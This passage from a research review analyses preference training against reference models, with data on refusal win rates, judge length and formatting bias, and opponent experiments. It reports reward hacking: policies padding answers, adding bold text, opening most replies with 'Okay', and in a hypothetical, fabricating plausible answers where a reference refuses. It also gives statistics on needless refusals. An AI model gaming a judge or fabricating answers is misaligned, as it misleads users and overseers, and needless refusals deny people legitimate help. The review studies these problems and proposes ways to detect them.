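| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% |

Refusals did better when the filter flagged the prompt, but they still lost about four times as often as they won. Voters seem to have been more forgiving of these refusals, though part of the difference may be because the other model is also more likely to refuse a flagged prompt, which would turn some losses into ties.

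Refusals won 15% of the time on prompts flagged for illegal activity and 17% on those flagged for hate, though the hate figure comes from only 41 refusals. They won 5% of the time on violent and sexual prompts. The table has identical results for violence and sexual content, and two categories of illegal activity also match each other. This suggests a copying error, so the category figures may be unreliable.

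The wording of a refusal also mattered. Among ethical refusals, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a win rate nine points higher, and the same increase in similarity to the prompt was associated with one 1.6 points higher. Pasch interprets this as people preferring a refusal that engages with the request to a stock apology, though some of the length effect may reflect a general preference for longer answers. For technical refusals, similarity was associated with a 2.5-point increase, and length made no clear difference.

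*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) supports the point about wording with a controlled experiment. In it, 480 people rated 3,840 responses while playing a role with either a harmless or a malicious motive, such as collecting classic jokes for a coffee-table book or looking for jokes to use against some group. The responses ranged from a flat refusal to full compliance. Partial compliance, which offers general information without usable detail and never openly refuses, lowered ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

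Participants liked full compliance best whatever motive they were assigned, and the motive made almost no difference to their ratings. This shows that the person asking is a poor judge of whether a model should have refused. The requests looked innocent and the experimenters screened the answers for harmful content, so the result isn't evidence that people enjoy receiving dangerous material.

People also prefer a wrong answer to a refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 participants a mix of correct answers, fabricated answers and refusals. Participants were most satisfied with the correct answers and least satisfied with the refusals, even though they rated the fabricated answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining a refusal helped only when refusals were rare.

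This preference makes a real exploit possible. In the earlier example, the reference refuses 20% of prompts. Suppose the policy learns to answer those prompts with plausible fabrications, which beat a refusal 80% of the time but beat the strong model's correct answers only 3% of the time (both figures are hypothetical). The policy's overall win rate rises from 50% to 56% against the reference, but only from 16.4% to 16.6% against the strong model. On the affected prompts, the odds rule predicts a win rate of 7.5% against the strong model. Most of the predicted gain is missing because guessing helps mainly when the opponent refuses.

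Votes don't measure changes in users' behaviour, which affects how far to trust these numbers. In *RAW* (2026), Kireyev estimated how refusals affect behaviour by using cases where a model refused some prompts and answered nearly identical ones, more or less by chance. In seven of the thirteen cases that allowed a precise estimate, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Simple comparisons could greatly overstate the effect, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model does. For the open model Koala-13b, users who met a refusal were 21 points less likely to continue, but the adjusted effect was only 3 points and could have been zero.

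The same problem affects comparing the 8% win rate of ethical refusals with the 36% win rate of normal answers, since the two rates come from different prompts. It is less serious for the 4% figure, where both answers respond to the same prompt.

### Human voters and model judges

Most preference training can't have a person judge every comparison. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the Arena comparisons. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o as judge and 27% with Llama, compared with 8% among human voters.

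The near-quadrupling overstates the disagreement. Both models called far fewer ties than people did, so their win rates were higher for every type of answer. GPT-4o had ethical refusals losing 50% of the time, almost exactly the human figure, and Llama had them losing 58%. Counting each tie as half a win gives a fairer comparison:

| Type of answer | Human voters | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
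| Normal | 51.5% | 50.5% | 51.5% |
| Ethical refusal | 28.5% | 40.5% | 34.5% |
| Technical refusal | 35.5% | 34% | 28.5% |

A real difference remains, but only for ethical refusals. People dislike them more than technical refusals, while both models judge them more favorably than technical ones. Pasch suggests that developers train models to be cautious, and that the models apply the same standard when they judge. The study can't confirm this because it didn't observe or vary the judges' training.

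The choice of judge changes how strongly a policy learns to stop refusing. With human voters, the gap between a normal answer and an ethical refusal is 23 points, so training would multiply the odds of answering rather than refusing by about 10 if the opponent is a typical Arena model and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1. With Llama as the judge, the gap is 17 points and the factor is 5.5. With GPT-4o, the gap is 10 points and the factor is 2.7. These figures are rough because refusals and normal answers come from different mixes of prompts, but the direction is clear enough. A refusing reference gives away fewer wins when the judge is a model like GPT-4o, and a policy trained with that judge is more likely to keep the refusals.

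Pasch warns that this bias could reinforce itself if model judges reward refusals in both training and later tests. Both judges are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) still treats the bias as a risk and guards against it by using two judges from different model families and analysing where they disagree.

Reward models also differ in how they score refusals. Zheng and colleagues scored the same styles of refusal with five reward models and with GPT-4o. Partial compliance, the style people minded least, often came last among the refusals. When the user's motive was malicious, several models gave their highest score to a flat refusal. On openly harmful requests, two reward models ranked full compliance first regardless of motive, while others ranked it lower. Two developers who start from the same refusing reference but use different reward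 models could therefore end up with policies that refuse very different things.

### Needless and warranted refusals

When a reference refuses to help an administrator secure a server, answering is a real improvement, and the gain carries over to other opponents, as in the 59% example. The Arena data suggest that many of the wins a policy could get against a refusing reference are of this type, since the filter flagged only 30% of the prompts behind ethical refusals. The filter is imperfect, though, and can flag a violent scene in a novel or miss a dangerous request in polite language.

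If the reference was right to refuse, a policy that answers has become worse, but its win rate still goes up. Voters sided against refusals even on flagged prompts, and votes don't measure harm to anyone other than the voter. Because this is a judge exploit, the policy will also beat a stronger model that rightly refuses, and testing it against more such models would only make it look better.

To tell these cases apart, developers can have reviewers mark which of the reference's refusals were warranted, independently of the votes, and then split W_refused into two win rates. A high win rate on the needless refusals is welcome as long as the new answers are correct. The policy should usually refuse too when the reference's refusal was warranted, so a win rate far above 50% on those prompts is a warning sign. Developers could then repair the reference's needless refusals and rerun the comparison,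 which would show how much of the policy's advantage depended on them.

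## Comparison data on short answers and distinctive style

Refusals made up only about 6% of the Arena answers, but every answer has a length and a style. If judges favor long, well-formatted answers, a terse or plain reference is easy to beat on almost every prompt. Some of those wins are deserved, because a longer answer can tell the reader more. Other wins are judge exploits, because the judges reward length or polish for its own sake. Either kind of gain is opponent-specific only if its value depends on how long or polished the opponent's answers are.

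### Information and padding

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 Turbo answer 805 prompts in several ways and then compare each version with its own ordinary answers. Answers pasted three times, which were longer but no more informative, had a win rate below 50%. Answers filled with broad, unrelated detail also lost. Asking for thorough coverage raised the win rate to 65.8%, and asking for brevity cut it to 16.0%. Human raters preferred the thorough answers 61.6% of the time and the brief ones 10.8%. Much of the advantage of longer answers therefore seems to come from the information they add.

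Some judges also prefer padded answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but no better, so a fair judge would call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer (−0.12). When Soumik instead cut answers off partway, all five judges chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. A reference so short that it leaves things out will therefore usually lose, even with judges that don't favor padding.

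The extra information doesn't have to be correct. Wu and Aji found in *Style Over Substance* that answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were just too short. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models that judge answers about images. These judges chose correctly more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was wrong in about a third of the pairs, but did little better than chance when it was wrong in half. A policy could therefore gain against a terse reference by adding plausible but false detail, much as fabricated answers gain against refusals.

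### AlpacaEval and its length correction

AlpacaEval is the best-known case of length distorting a public leaderboard. A model judge compares each model's answers to 805 fixed prompts with those of a single reference. The first reference was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, but the maintainers later replaced it with GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model whose answers average 364 words. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the designers did not correct for length at first because people's preferences were similar to the judge's in the data they had analysed. Once AlpacaEval became a leaderboard, models could exploit the judge's preferences in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

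To measure the effect, Dubois and colleagues added an instruction asking each model either for as much detail as possible or for the shortest answer that still contained everything necessary. The reference was GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers throughout:

| Model | Win rate: concise | Ordinary | Verbose | Corrected: concise | Ordinary | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
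| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 5.9% | 6.8% |

One sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's score against itself by 41 points. The corrected columns come from a regression that Dubois and colleagues fitted to the judge's verdicts. It splits the log-odds that model m beats reference b on prompt x into three parts:

log-odds = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh((length_m − length_b) / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

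Here θ is a model's general strength, φ is the weight of length for this pair of models, and s is the standard deviation of their length differences. The last term accounts for the prompt's difficulty. Tanh is steep near zero and flattens towards −1 and 1, so each further increase in length matters less. After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and average the resulting win probabilities over all prompts to estimate what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of equal length.

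As an invented example that ignores prompt difficulty, suppose a model is weaker than the reference by 0.5, φ is 1, and its answer to some prompt is one standard deviation longer. The length part is tanh(1), or 0.76, so the log-odds are 0.26 and the model wins 56.5% of the time. Without the length part, the log-odds are −0.5 and it wins 37.8% of the time. On the real leaderboard, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 15.8%, while an open model that was trained on preferences and gave answers more than twice as long scored 34.9%. After the correction, their scores were nearly equal, at 30.2% for GPT-4 and 30.0% for the open model.

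The corrected scores also agreed better with the ranking of models by human votes on Chatbot Arena, with a rank correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94. But they can overcorrect. For GPT-4 Turbo's brief answers, Hu and colleagues obtained a corrected win rate of 35.2%, compared with 16.0% before correction and 10.8% among human raters. The correction estimates the win rate at equal length, but people comparing a brief answer with a long one take length into account.

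### Changing the length of the reference

The regression assumes that the value of extra words depends on the opponent. With s at 100 words and φ at 1, lengthening an answer from 200 to 300 words adds 0.76 to the log-odds against a 200-word opponent, 0.20 against a 400-word opponent and 0.08 against a 50-word one. Under this formula, extra words help most when they take the answer past the opponent's length, and a policy that starts as a copy of its reference starts at that length. But Dubois and colleagues chose the curve because diminishing returns seemed reasonable, and all their comparisons used GPT-4 Turbo as the reference, so those comparisons are weak evidence about other opponents.

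Hu and colleagues varied length more systematically. They had GPT-4 Turbo write answers within five word limits and compared each set with its ordinary answers:

| Average length of answer | Win rate against ordinary answers |
|---|---|
| 146 words | 20.7% |
| 355 words | 47.3% |
| 541 words | 62.6% |
| 708 words | 71.2% |
| 913 words | 67.0% |

Somewhere beyond 700 words, more length stopped helping. The odds rule turns these figures into forecasts for shorter and longer references, if each set of answers has one fixed score:

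| Change in the policy's answers | Gain against a 146-word reference (forecast) | Gain against the 364-word reference (measured) | Gain against a 708-word reference (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 146 to 355 words | 27.5 points | 26.6 points | 17.1 points |
| From 355 to 708 words | 13.0 points | 23.9 points | 23.3 points |

Against the terse reference, the first increase in length raises the policy's win rate a lot. The second raises it much less, because by then the policy already wins 77% of the time. Training against a terse reference should therefore push a policy towards medium-length answers more than towards very long ones. These differences are ordinary saturation, and an opponent-specific gain would show up only as a departure from the forecasts.

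Some departures do appear in a second experiment, in which Hu and colleagues matched the reference to each answer's length. If an answer had 150 words, for example, its opponent was a GPT-4 Turbo answer of under 200 words. Both GPT-4 Turbo and people judged the results:

| Answers | Fixed reference: GPT-4 Turbo | Fixed reference: people | Matched reference: GPT-4 Turbo | Matched reference: people |
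|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, brief | 16.0% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, thorough | 65.8% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, brief | 11.1% | 5.7% | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, thorough | 50.8% | 46.1% | 43.0% | 42.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, brief | 13.2% | 9.2% | 7.4% | 8.6% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, thorough | 42.7% | 45.5% | 38.9% | 40.0% |

With human raters, GPT-4 Turbo scored 51 points higher for thorough answers than for brief ones against the fixed reference, but only 26 points higher against matched references. The advantage shrank less for Llama, from 40 points to 35, and for Qwen, from 36 to 31.

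GPT-4 Turbo's brief answers did better against shorter references, but Llama's and Qwen's did not. If Llama's and Qwen's brief answers mostly had fewer than 200 words, the odds rule predicts that they would win 32% and 37% of the time against the short references. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, they won 6% and 7%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote these references to a word limit, and when neither answer is long, the quality of the content may decide which one wins. Averaging over very different prompts may explain part of the error, but the error is large enough that win rates against one long reference are a poor guide to results against a short one.

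### How much of a training gain is length

Hu and colleagues also used matched references to test Tülu 2 models of three sizes before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO made the answers about 80 words longer.

| Model size | Win rate against the fixed reference | Win rate against matched references | Odds multiplied by (fixed) | Odds multiplied by (matched) |
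|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 3.6% → 8.3% | 5.8% → 9.0% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 13 billion | 4.4% → 10.8% | 8.1% → 13.2% | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 70 billion | 7.3% → 15.7% | 10.9% → 17.9% | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Once the lengths matched, 68% to 84% of the gain in percentage points remained. But the models started from higher win rates against the length-matched references, where the same improvement adds more points. Only about half to two-thirds of the gain in log-odds remained.

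In an earlier study, length explained much more. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO (proximal policy optimization), then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, on three sets of preferences: human judgements of long answers (WebGPT), votes on technical questions (Stack) and automatically generated preferences between chat replies (RLCD). To isolate the effect of length, they grouped answers from before and after training by similar length and measured how much the reward model's score rose within each group. They also trained policies with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. As a simpler comparison, they sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest.

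| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens (word fragments) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

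A model trained with a reward that ignored content did about as well against the SFT model as one trained with a reward learned from preferences. The judges were language models, which may favor longer answers. The 2% figure is also uncertain, because few WebGPT answers from before and after training were similar in length. With a stronger KL penalty, the share was 15%.

But length alone can't explain all of these wins. On WebGPT, the length-trained policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Without a KL penalty, the length-trained policy wrote 167 tokens and won 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to reach its target length with more descriptive answers.

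Training can also improve answers without lengthening them. Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack preferences so that longer answers were no more likely to win. The policy trained on the balanced data averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the SFT model, and beat the policy trained on the original preferences 57% of the time.

Every policy trained on length alone was compared only with the SFT model it came from, so these results can't show whether its gain was specific to that opponent. None of these studies trained one policy against a terse reference and another against a verbose one while keeping everything else the same.

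### Newer judges and reward models

A preference for length persists, but it varies a lot between judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared model judges with human annotators in several languages. When the annotators called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, with rates from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. GPT-4o-mini favored longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, while two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favored them about two points less.

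Some newer reward models favour concise answers. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), reward models had to pick the correct solution to a school maths problem over an incorrect one. An older model was right 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. For a newer one, Skywork-Qwen-8B, the figures were 71.0% and 84.9%, and the three other recent models also did better with concise solutions. But *PIKA* (2025) found a mild preference for length in open-ended answers. Given five candidates for each of 5,000 prompts, a reward model chose the longest 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

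A developer who starts from a terse reference today might therefore see strong pressure towards longer answers, or almost none, depending on the judge. Correcting for a judge's length bias can cause other problems. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. The penalty shortened the model's answers as intended, but they also became more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

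Replacing a fixed reference with the policy's own samples may not remove the advantage of padding either. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, pair each sample with another from the same policy, so the opponent's answers lengthen as the policy's do. They still give longer winners a smaller reward, apparently because they expected padding to help an answer win even against another from the same policy.

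### Lists, bold text and emojis

Formatting is easier to isolate than length, because an experimenter can remove it without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested six features, building 200 pairs of answers for each that were identical except for that feature. An unbiased judge would prefer the version with the feature 50% of the time.

| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | ArmoRM, a reward model |
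|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% | 98% |
| Lists | 75.8% | 50.5% |
| Emojis | 86.8% | 55% |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5% | 34.5% |
| Links | 87.3% | 27% |
| Agreeable opening | 88.8% | 28.5% |

A small amount of biased data can create these preferences. A reward model chose lists 51% of the time when its training data had none, and 77.5% of the time after the researchers added biased examples amounting to 0.7% of the data. Policies then exploited such preferences. DPO on a fixed set of answers increased the use of bold and lists, and methods that kept sampling new answers from the policy increased it further.

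An answer with bold text beats the same answer without it 89.5% of the time. This is a judge exploit, and the gain transfers completely, as in the earlier example of a policy that stopped refusing. Adding bold raises the win rate by 39.5 points against a plain opponent and by the same amount against one that already uses bold. These pairs have only two levels of formatting, and an experiment needs at least three to find an opponent-specific effect.

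Some model judges favor formatting much more than people do. In Soumik's tests, four of the five judges strongly favored answers with markdown (codes for headings, bold and lists) over the same content in plain prose, with bias scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time.

Chatbot Arena's votes suggest the same. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry regression that ranks models. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold. When length was left out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent appeal of lists comes from the length of the answers that contain them. After correction for both length and formatting, Grok-2-mini fell from sixth to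 eighteenth, and Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. LMSYS points out that these data are observational. An answer that shows its reasoning, for example, may be both longer and better as a result.

LMSYS measures relative length as the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. Lengthening an answer from 20 tokens to 40 thus counts for nearly five times as much against a 20-token opponent as against a 500-token one. Like AlpacaEval's curve, this is a reasonable assumption about opponents that the regression does not test.

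### Openings and warmth

Training can lead a model to start most of its answers with the same word. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* describes a model trained to write a counsellor's replies, with its only reward coming from a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The share of replies starting with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The reward kept rising, while the score on an outside counselling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. The model was not trained against an opponent, so the habit is evidence that it exploited the reward model rather than a weakness in a reference model.

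For warmth, there are human votes that cover many combinations of opponents. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, used a language model to sort Arena answers into five tones, from very negative (angry or sarcastic) to very positive (enthusiastic and encouraging). They then reported how often each tone beat each of the others. If the appeal of warmth depended on facing a cold opponent, the advantage of a very positive answer over a neutral one would shrink as the opponent became warmer:

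| Opponent's tone | Neutral answer wins | Very positive answer wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 46.0% | 57.0% | 11.0 points |
| Negative | 63.9% | 78.3% | 14.4 points |
| Neutral | 50% | 63.7% | 13.7 points |
| Positive | 41.4% | 55.0% | 13.6 points |
| Very positive | 36.3% | 50% | 13.7 points |

(The 50% entries follow from symmetry.) The advantage hardly changes. The odds rule also works well here. Very positive answers beat positive ones 55.0% of the time, and positive ones beat neutral ones 58.6% of the time. From these two rates, the rule gives 63.4% for very positive against neutral, and the actual figure is 63.7%.

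Very positive answers do better than positive ones against every tone except very negative. Against very negative answers, positive answers win 59.7% of the time and very positive ones 57.0%. Chen and colleagues think very negative answers often come from users who ask a model to insult them, so these comparisons probably involve unusual prompts.

The models and prompts differ between pairings, and warm answers may also be better in other ways. Still, this is the most direct evidence on whether a style's value depends on the opponent's style. It suggests that a policy that learned warmth by beating a flat, neutral reference would keep most of that gain against warmer opponents. But the votes come from finished models, and optimisation against one neutral reference could produce kinds of warmth that these comparisons don't include.

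## Training experiments with language models

Munos and colleagues trained eight summarisation policies with the same settings but different opponents, ranging from the fixed SFT model to the policy itself, and then compared the finished policies with one another. The policy trained against the SFT model lost heavily to the others. Munos and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to that opponent, but their figures better fit a simpler explanation, that it was a weaker policy overall, even at beating the SFT model.

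### Eight opponents for one summariser

All eight policies started from the same SFT model, a T5X-Large network with 770 million parameters that had learned to summarise Reddit posts. The judge in training was a preference model with 3 billion parameters, fitted to 92,820 human comparisons of summaries. At each step, the policy writes a summary y, the opponent writes a summary y′ of the same text, and the judge estimates the chance that y is better. The update changes the log-probability of y in proportion to

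P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − τ · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The training objective makes a summary more likely if it wins more than half the time and includes a KL penalty. Every run used 10,000 steps, τ = 0.008 and the SFT model as the anchor, so only the opponent changed.

Most of the opponents were blends of the current policy and the SFT model. A number β between 0 and 1 sets the SFT model's share, and the blend gives each summary a probability proportional to

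π(y)^(1−β) · π_ref(y)^β

At β = 0 the policy competes with itself, which is called self-play, and at β = 1 it competes with the fixed SFT model. Suppose the SFT model writes a good summary 10% of the time and the current policy 90% of the time. The blend then writes a good one 84% of the time at β = 0.125, 50% at β = 0.5 and 25% at β = 0.75. A blended opponent improves along with the policy but lags behind it. (In practice the blending happens one token at a time, which only approximates the formula.)

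PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger Google model that played no part in training, judged the finished policies. It compared 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies, so the margin of error is at most 2.3 points. The comparison also included a policy trained in the usual way, to maximise a reward model's score.

| Opponent in training | Win rate over the SFT model | Over the self-play policy | Over the reward-trained policy |
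|---|---|---|---|
| Itself (β = 0) | 98.3% | 50% | 48.9% |
| Blend, β = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.2% | 59.8% |
| Blend, β = 0.25 | 98.9% | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| Blend, β = 0.375 | 98.7% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Blend, β = 0.5 | 98.5% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| Blend, β = 0.625 | 98.2% | 45.1% | 43.6% |
| Blend, β = 0.75 | 96.5% | 31.0% | 28.4% |
| Fixed SFT model (β = 1) | 94.3% | 21.1% | 14.8% |
| None (reward model) | 99.0% | 51.1% | 50% |

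The SFT model was a weak reference, since every policy beat it at least 94% of the time. But the policy trained against it (the fixed-opponent policy) won only about a fifth of its comparisons with the self-play policy and about a seventh of those with the reward-trained policy.

### An exploit or a weaker policy?

Munos and colleagues call the suspected problem "preference hacking". (Their discussion describes the 94% figure as a win rate over the self-play policy, but their table and their account of the training show that the opponent was the SFT model.)

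A policy that had learned to exploit the SFT model should at least beat it often. In the tablecloth example, the policy trained against the reference beat it more often than the policy trained against itself did. Here the order is reversed, and the fixed-opponent policy had the lowest win rate over the SFT model of all thirteen trained policies in the study, including four whose opponents came from averaging the policy's past parameters.

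The odds rule gives an expected win rate for the fixed-opponent policy against the self-play policy. Munos and colleagues did not make this calculation, but their table contains the win rates needed for it. The fixed-opponent policy's odds against the SFT model are 0.943/0.057, or 16.5. The SFT model's odds against the self-play policy are 0.017/0.983, or 0.0173. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.286, which correspond to an expected win rate of 22.2%. The actual win rate was 21.1%.

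| Opponent | Forecast for the fixed-opponent policy | Range from sampling error | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 22.2% | 16–30% | 21.1% |
| Reward-trained policy | 14.3% | 9–21% | 14.8% |
| Blend, β = 0.125 | 23.3% | 17–31% | 16.3% |
| Blend, β = 0.5 | 20.1% | 14–27% | 16.1% |
| Blend, β = 0.75 | 37.5% | 31–45% | 34.2% |

The ranges are wide because the forecasts start from win rates close to 100%. The SFT model won only about 34 of its 2,000 comparisons with the self-play policy and 20 of its comparisons with the reward-trained policy, so changing a few verdicts would move the forecasts by several points. Prompts of unequal difficulty could also distort the forecasts.

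Against the twelve opponents other than the SFT model, the fixed-opponent policy scored an average of 2.5 points below its forecast. An exploit would also produce a shortfall, but this one is small. It would disappear if the policy's true win rate over the SFT model were about 93.5% instead of 94.3%, which is within the margin of error. An exploit like the showy answer in the tablecloth example, which fell 43 points short of its forecast, would be easy to see in these data.

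Scores from the training judge complicate this a little. Munos and colleagues report them with each policy's KL penalty included, based on 1,000 comparisons per pair. The fixed-opponent policy scored 8.2% against the self-play policy, where the odds rule gives 21%, and 16.7% against the reward-trained policy, where it gives 26%. Both shortfalls are too large to be chance. But the reward-trained policy also fell short against the self-play policy, scoring 25.9% where the rule gives 43%. The rule therefore fails on this measure even for a policy that had no opponent in training and so could not have specialised in beating the SFT model. This is not very surprising, because the scores are not pure win rates and the self-play policy was trained on the same judge.

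The same scores contain stronger evidence against an exploit. The fixed-opponent policy was trained to maximise its score against the SFT model, which is its win rate minus τ times its KL divergence from that model. It scored 93.3%, while the self-play policy scored 98.1% and the best blend 98.6%. All twelve other policies scored higher than the fixed-opponent policy on this objective, so it was still well short of a best response when training stopped. The experiment therefore can't show what a best response to the SFT model would look like, or how it would do against stronger policies.

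Saturation probably held it back. Suppose a policy already beats the SFT model 95% of the time, and it samples two summaries. One would beat the policy's typical summary 60% of the time, and the other only 40%. By the odds rule, they beat the SFT model 96.6% and 92.7% of the time. Leaving out the KL term, the formula gives these pushes:

| | Push in self-play | Push against the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
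| Better summary | +0.10 | +0.47 |
| Worse summary | −0.10 | +0.43 |

Self-play makes the better summary more likely and the worse one less likely. Training against the SFT model pushes both up strongly, and the difference between them is only a fifth as big. The shared part of the push cancels out over many samples, but until then it adds noise, so the policy learns less in the same number of steps. The table of opponents fits this account, since results hold up until the SFT model makes up more than half of the blend and then fall steeply.

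*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports a similar result in a card game. Self-play worked better than training against one fixed scripted strategy, apparently even for beating that strategy.

### The same task with tuned settings

Munos and colleagues warn that they used the same settings for every opponent and did not try to optimise them. Calandriello and colleagues, an overlapping team, used the same task, model size and judge (PaLM 2), but tuned each method separately. They tried several penalty strengths, tested checkpoints every 2,000 steps up to 30,000, and trained the best version of each method with three random seeds.

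After tuning, the blend with β = 0.125 beat the reward-trained policy 72.9% of the time, compared with 59.8% in the untuned experiment, which multiplies its odds of winning by 1.8. The fixed-opponent policy would have needed its odds multiplied by 5.8 to match the reward-trained policy, so a similar benefit from tuning would still have left it much weaker. It might have benefited more than the others, though, because a policy that learns slowly has more to gain from extra steps. The main comparison in the tuned study has no policy trained only against the SFT model, so how much tuning would help such a policy remains unknown. The 72.9% may be slightly too high, since the experimenters chose each method's settings by its win rate over the reward-trained policy.

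In the untuned experiment, the policy trained against the β = 0.125 blend beat the self-play policy 59.2% of the time, which seemed to show that including some of the SFT model in the opponent is useful. The blend had no clear advantage in the tuned study, where the best method, the self-play version of Identity Policy Optimisation, scored 51.5% against its own blended version, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Both the tuning and the training algorithm had changed, and either could explain the different result.

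The tuned results can also be used to check the odds rule, because their win rates are far from 100%. The self-play version of Identity Policy Optimisation beat DPO 60.8% of the time, and DPO beat the reward-trained policy 72.7% of the time. From these two figures, the rule predicts that the self-play version would beat the reward-trained policy 80.5% of the time, close to the actual 79.1%. Using the β = 0.125 blend as the intermediate opponent instead of DPO gives a prediction of 81.5%. The rule therefore works well for this task and judge, which supports applying it to the earlier table.

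Calandriello and colleagues also compared training on fresh samples from the policy with training on a fixed collection of human-judged summaries. In the fixed version of Identity Policy Optimisation, the policy is in effect trained to beat whatever model wrote the collection. Fresh samples gave much better results against both the reward-trained policy and the SFT model. They point out that their set-up strongly favours fresh samples, because the SFT model could already write good summaries. The two versions differ in which summaries the policy learns from as well as in the opponent, so the result can't be attributed to the opponent alone.

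### References of different quality in long-form writing

In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of a fixed reference. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model they had already fine-tuned for long-form writing. For each prompt, Qwen-Plus, a larger model from the same family, compared the policy's article with a stored reference article and gave a reward of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The researchers always put the policy's article second because model judges tend to favor the answer they read first. This made the reference a little harder to beat.

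The final test, WritingBench, is a reasonable test of transfer because a different judge scores each article without comparing it to an opponent's.

| Source of the reference articles | WritingBench score after training | Change from before training |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own starting model | 86.80 | +3.09 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 | +3.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 | +2.44 |
| The best available article for each prompt | 82.51 | −1.20 |

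In Lei and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained against self-generated references ended up only 0.18 points behind the one trained against Qwen-Plus. That gap is smaller than the standard deviation across repeated evaluations of the Qwen-Plus version, which was 0.23 points and doesn't include the variation that repeated training runs would add. Lei and colleagues conclude that self-generated references are too weak, because training against them soon saturates. That may describe the training curve, but the weak reference made almost no difference to the final score.

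This is the best evidence so far that a policy can train against its own SFT model and improve in general. A policy that had learned only to exploit the SFT model's faults should not gain three points on a test without an opponent, unless those faults also lower scores on that test. But the starting model was only relatively weak. Before training, it scored 83.71 on WritingBench, slightly above GPT-4o at 83.42, so it was far better than a reference that refuses a fifth of its prompts or answers in one line. On the prompts chosen for training, the best available article scored about nine points higher than the starting model's own. The experiment also lacks win rates against the starting model and against stronger opponents, which are needed to calculate how much of the policy's advantage over its reference failed to transfer.

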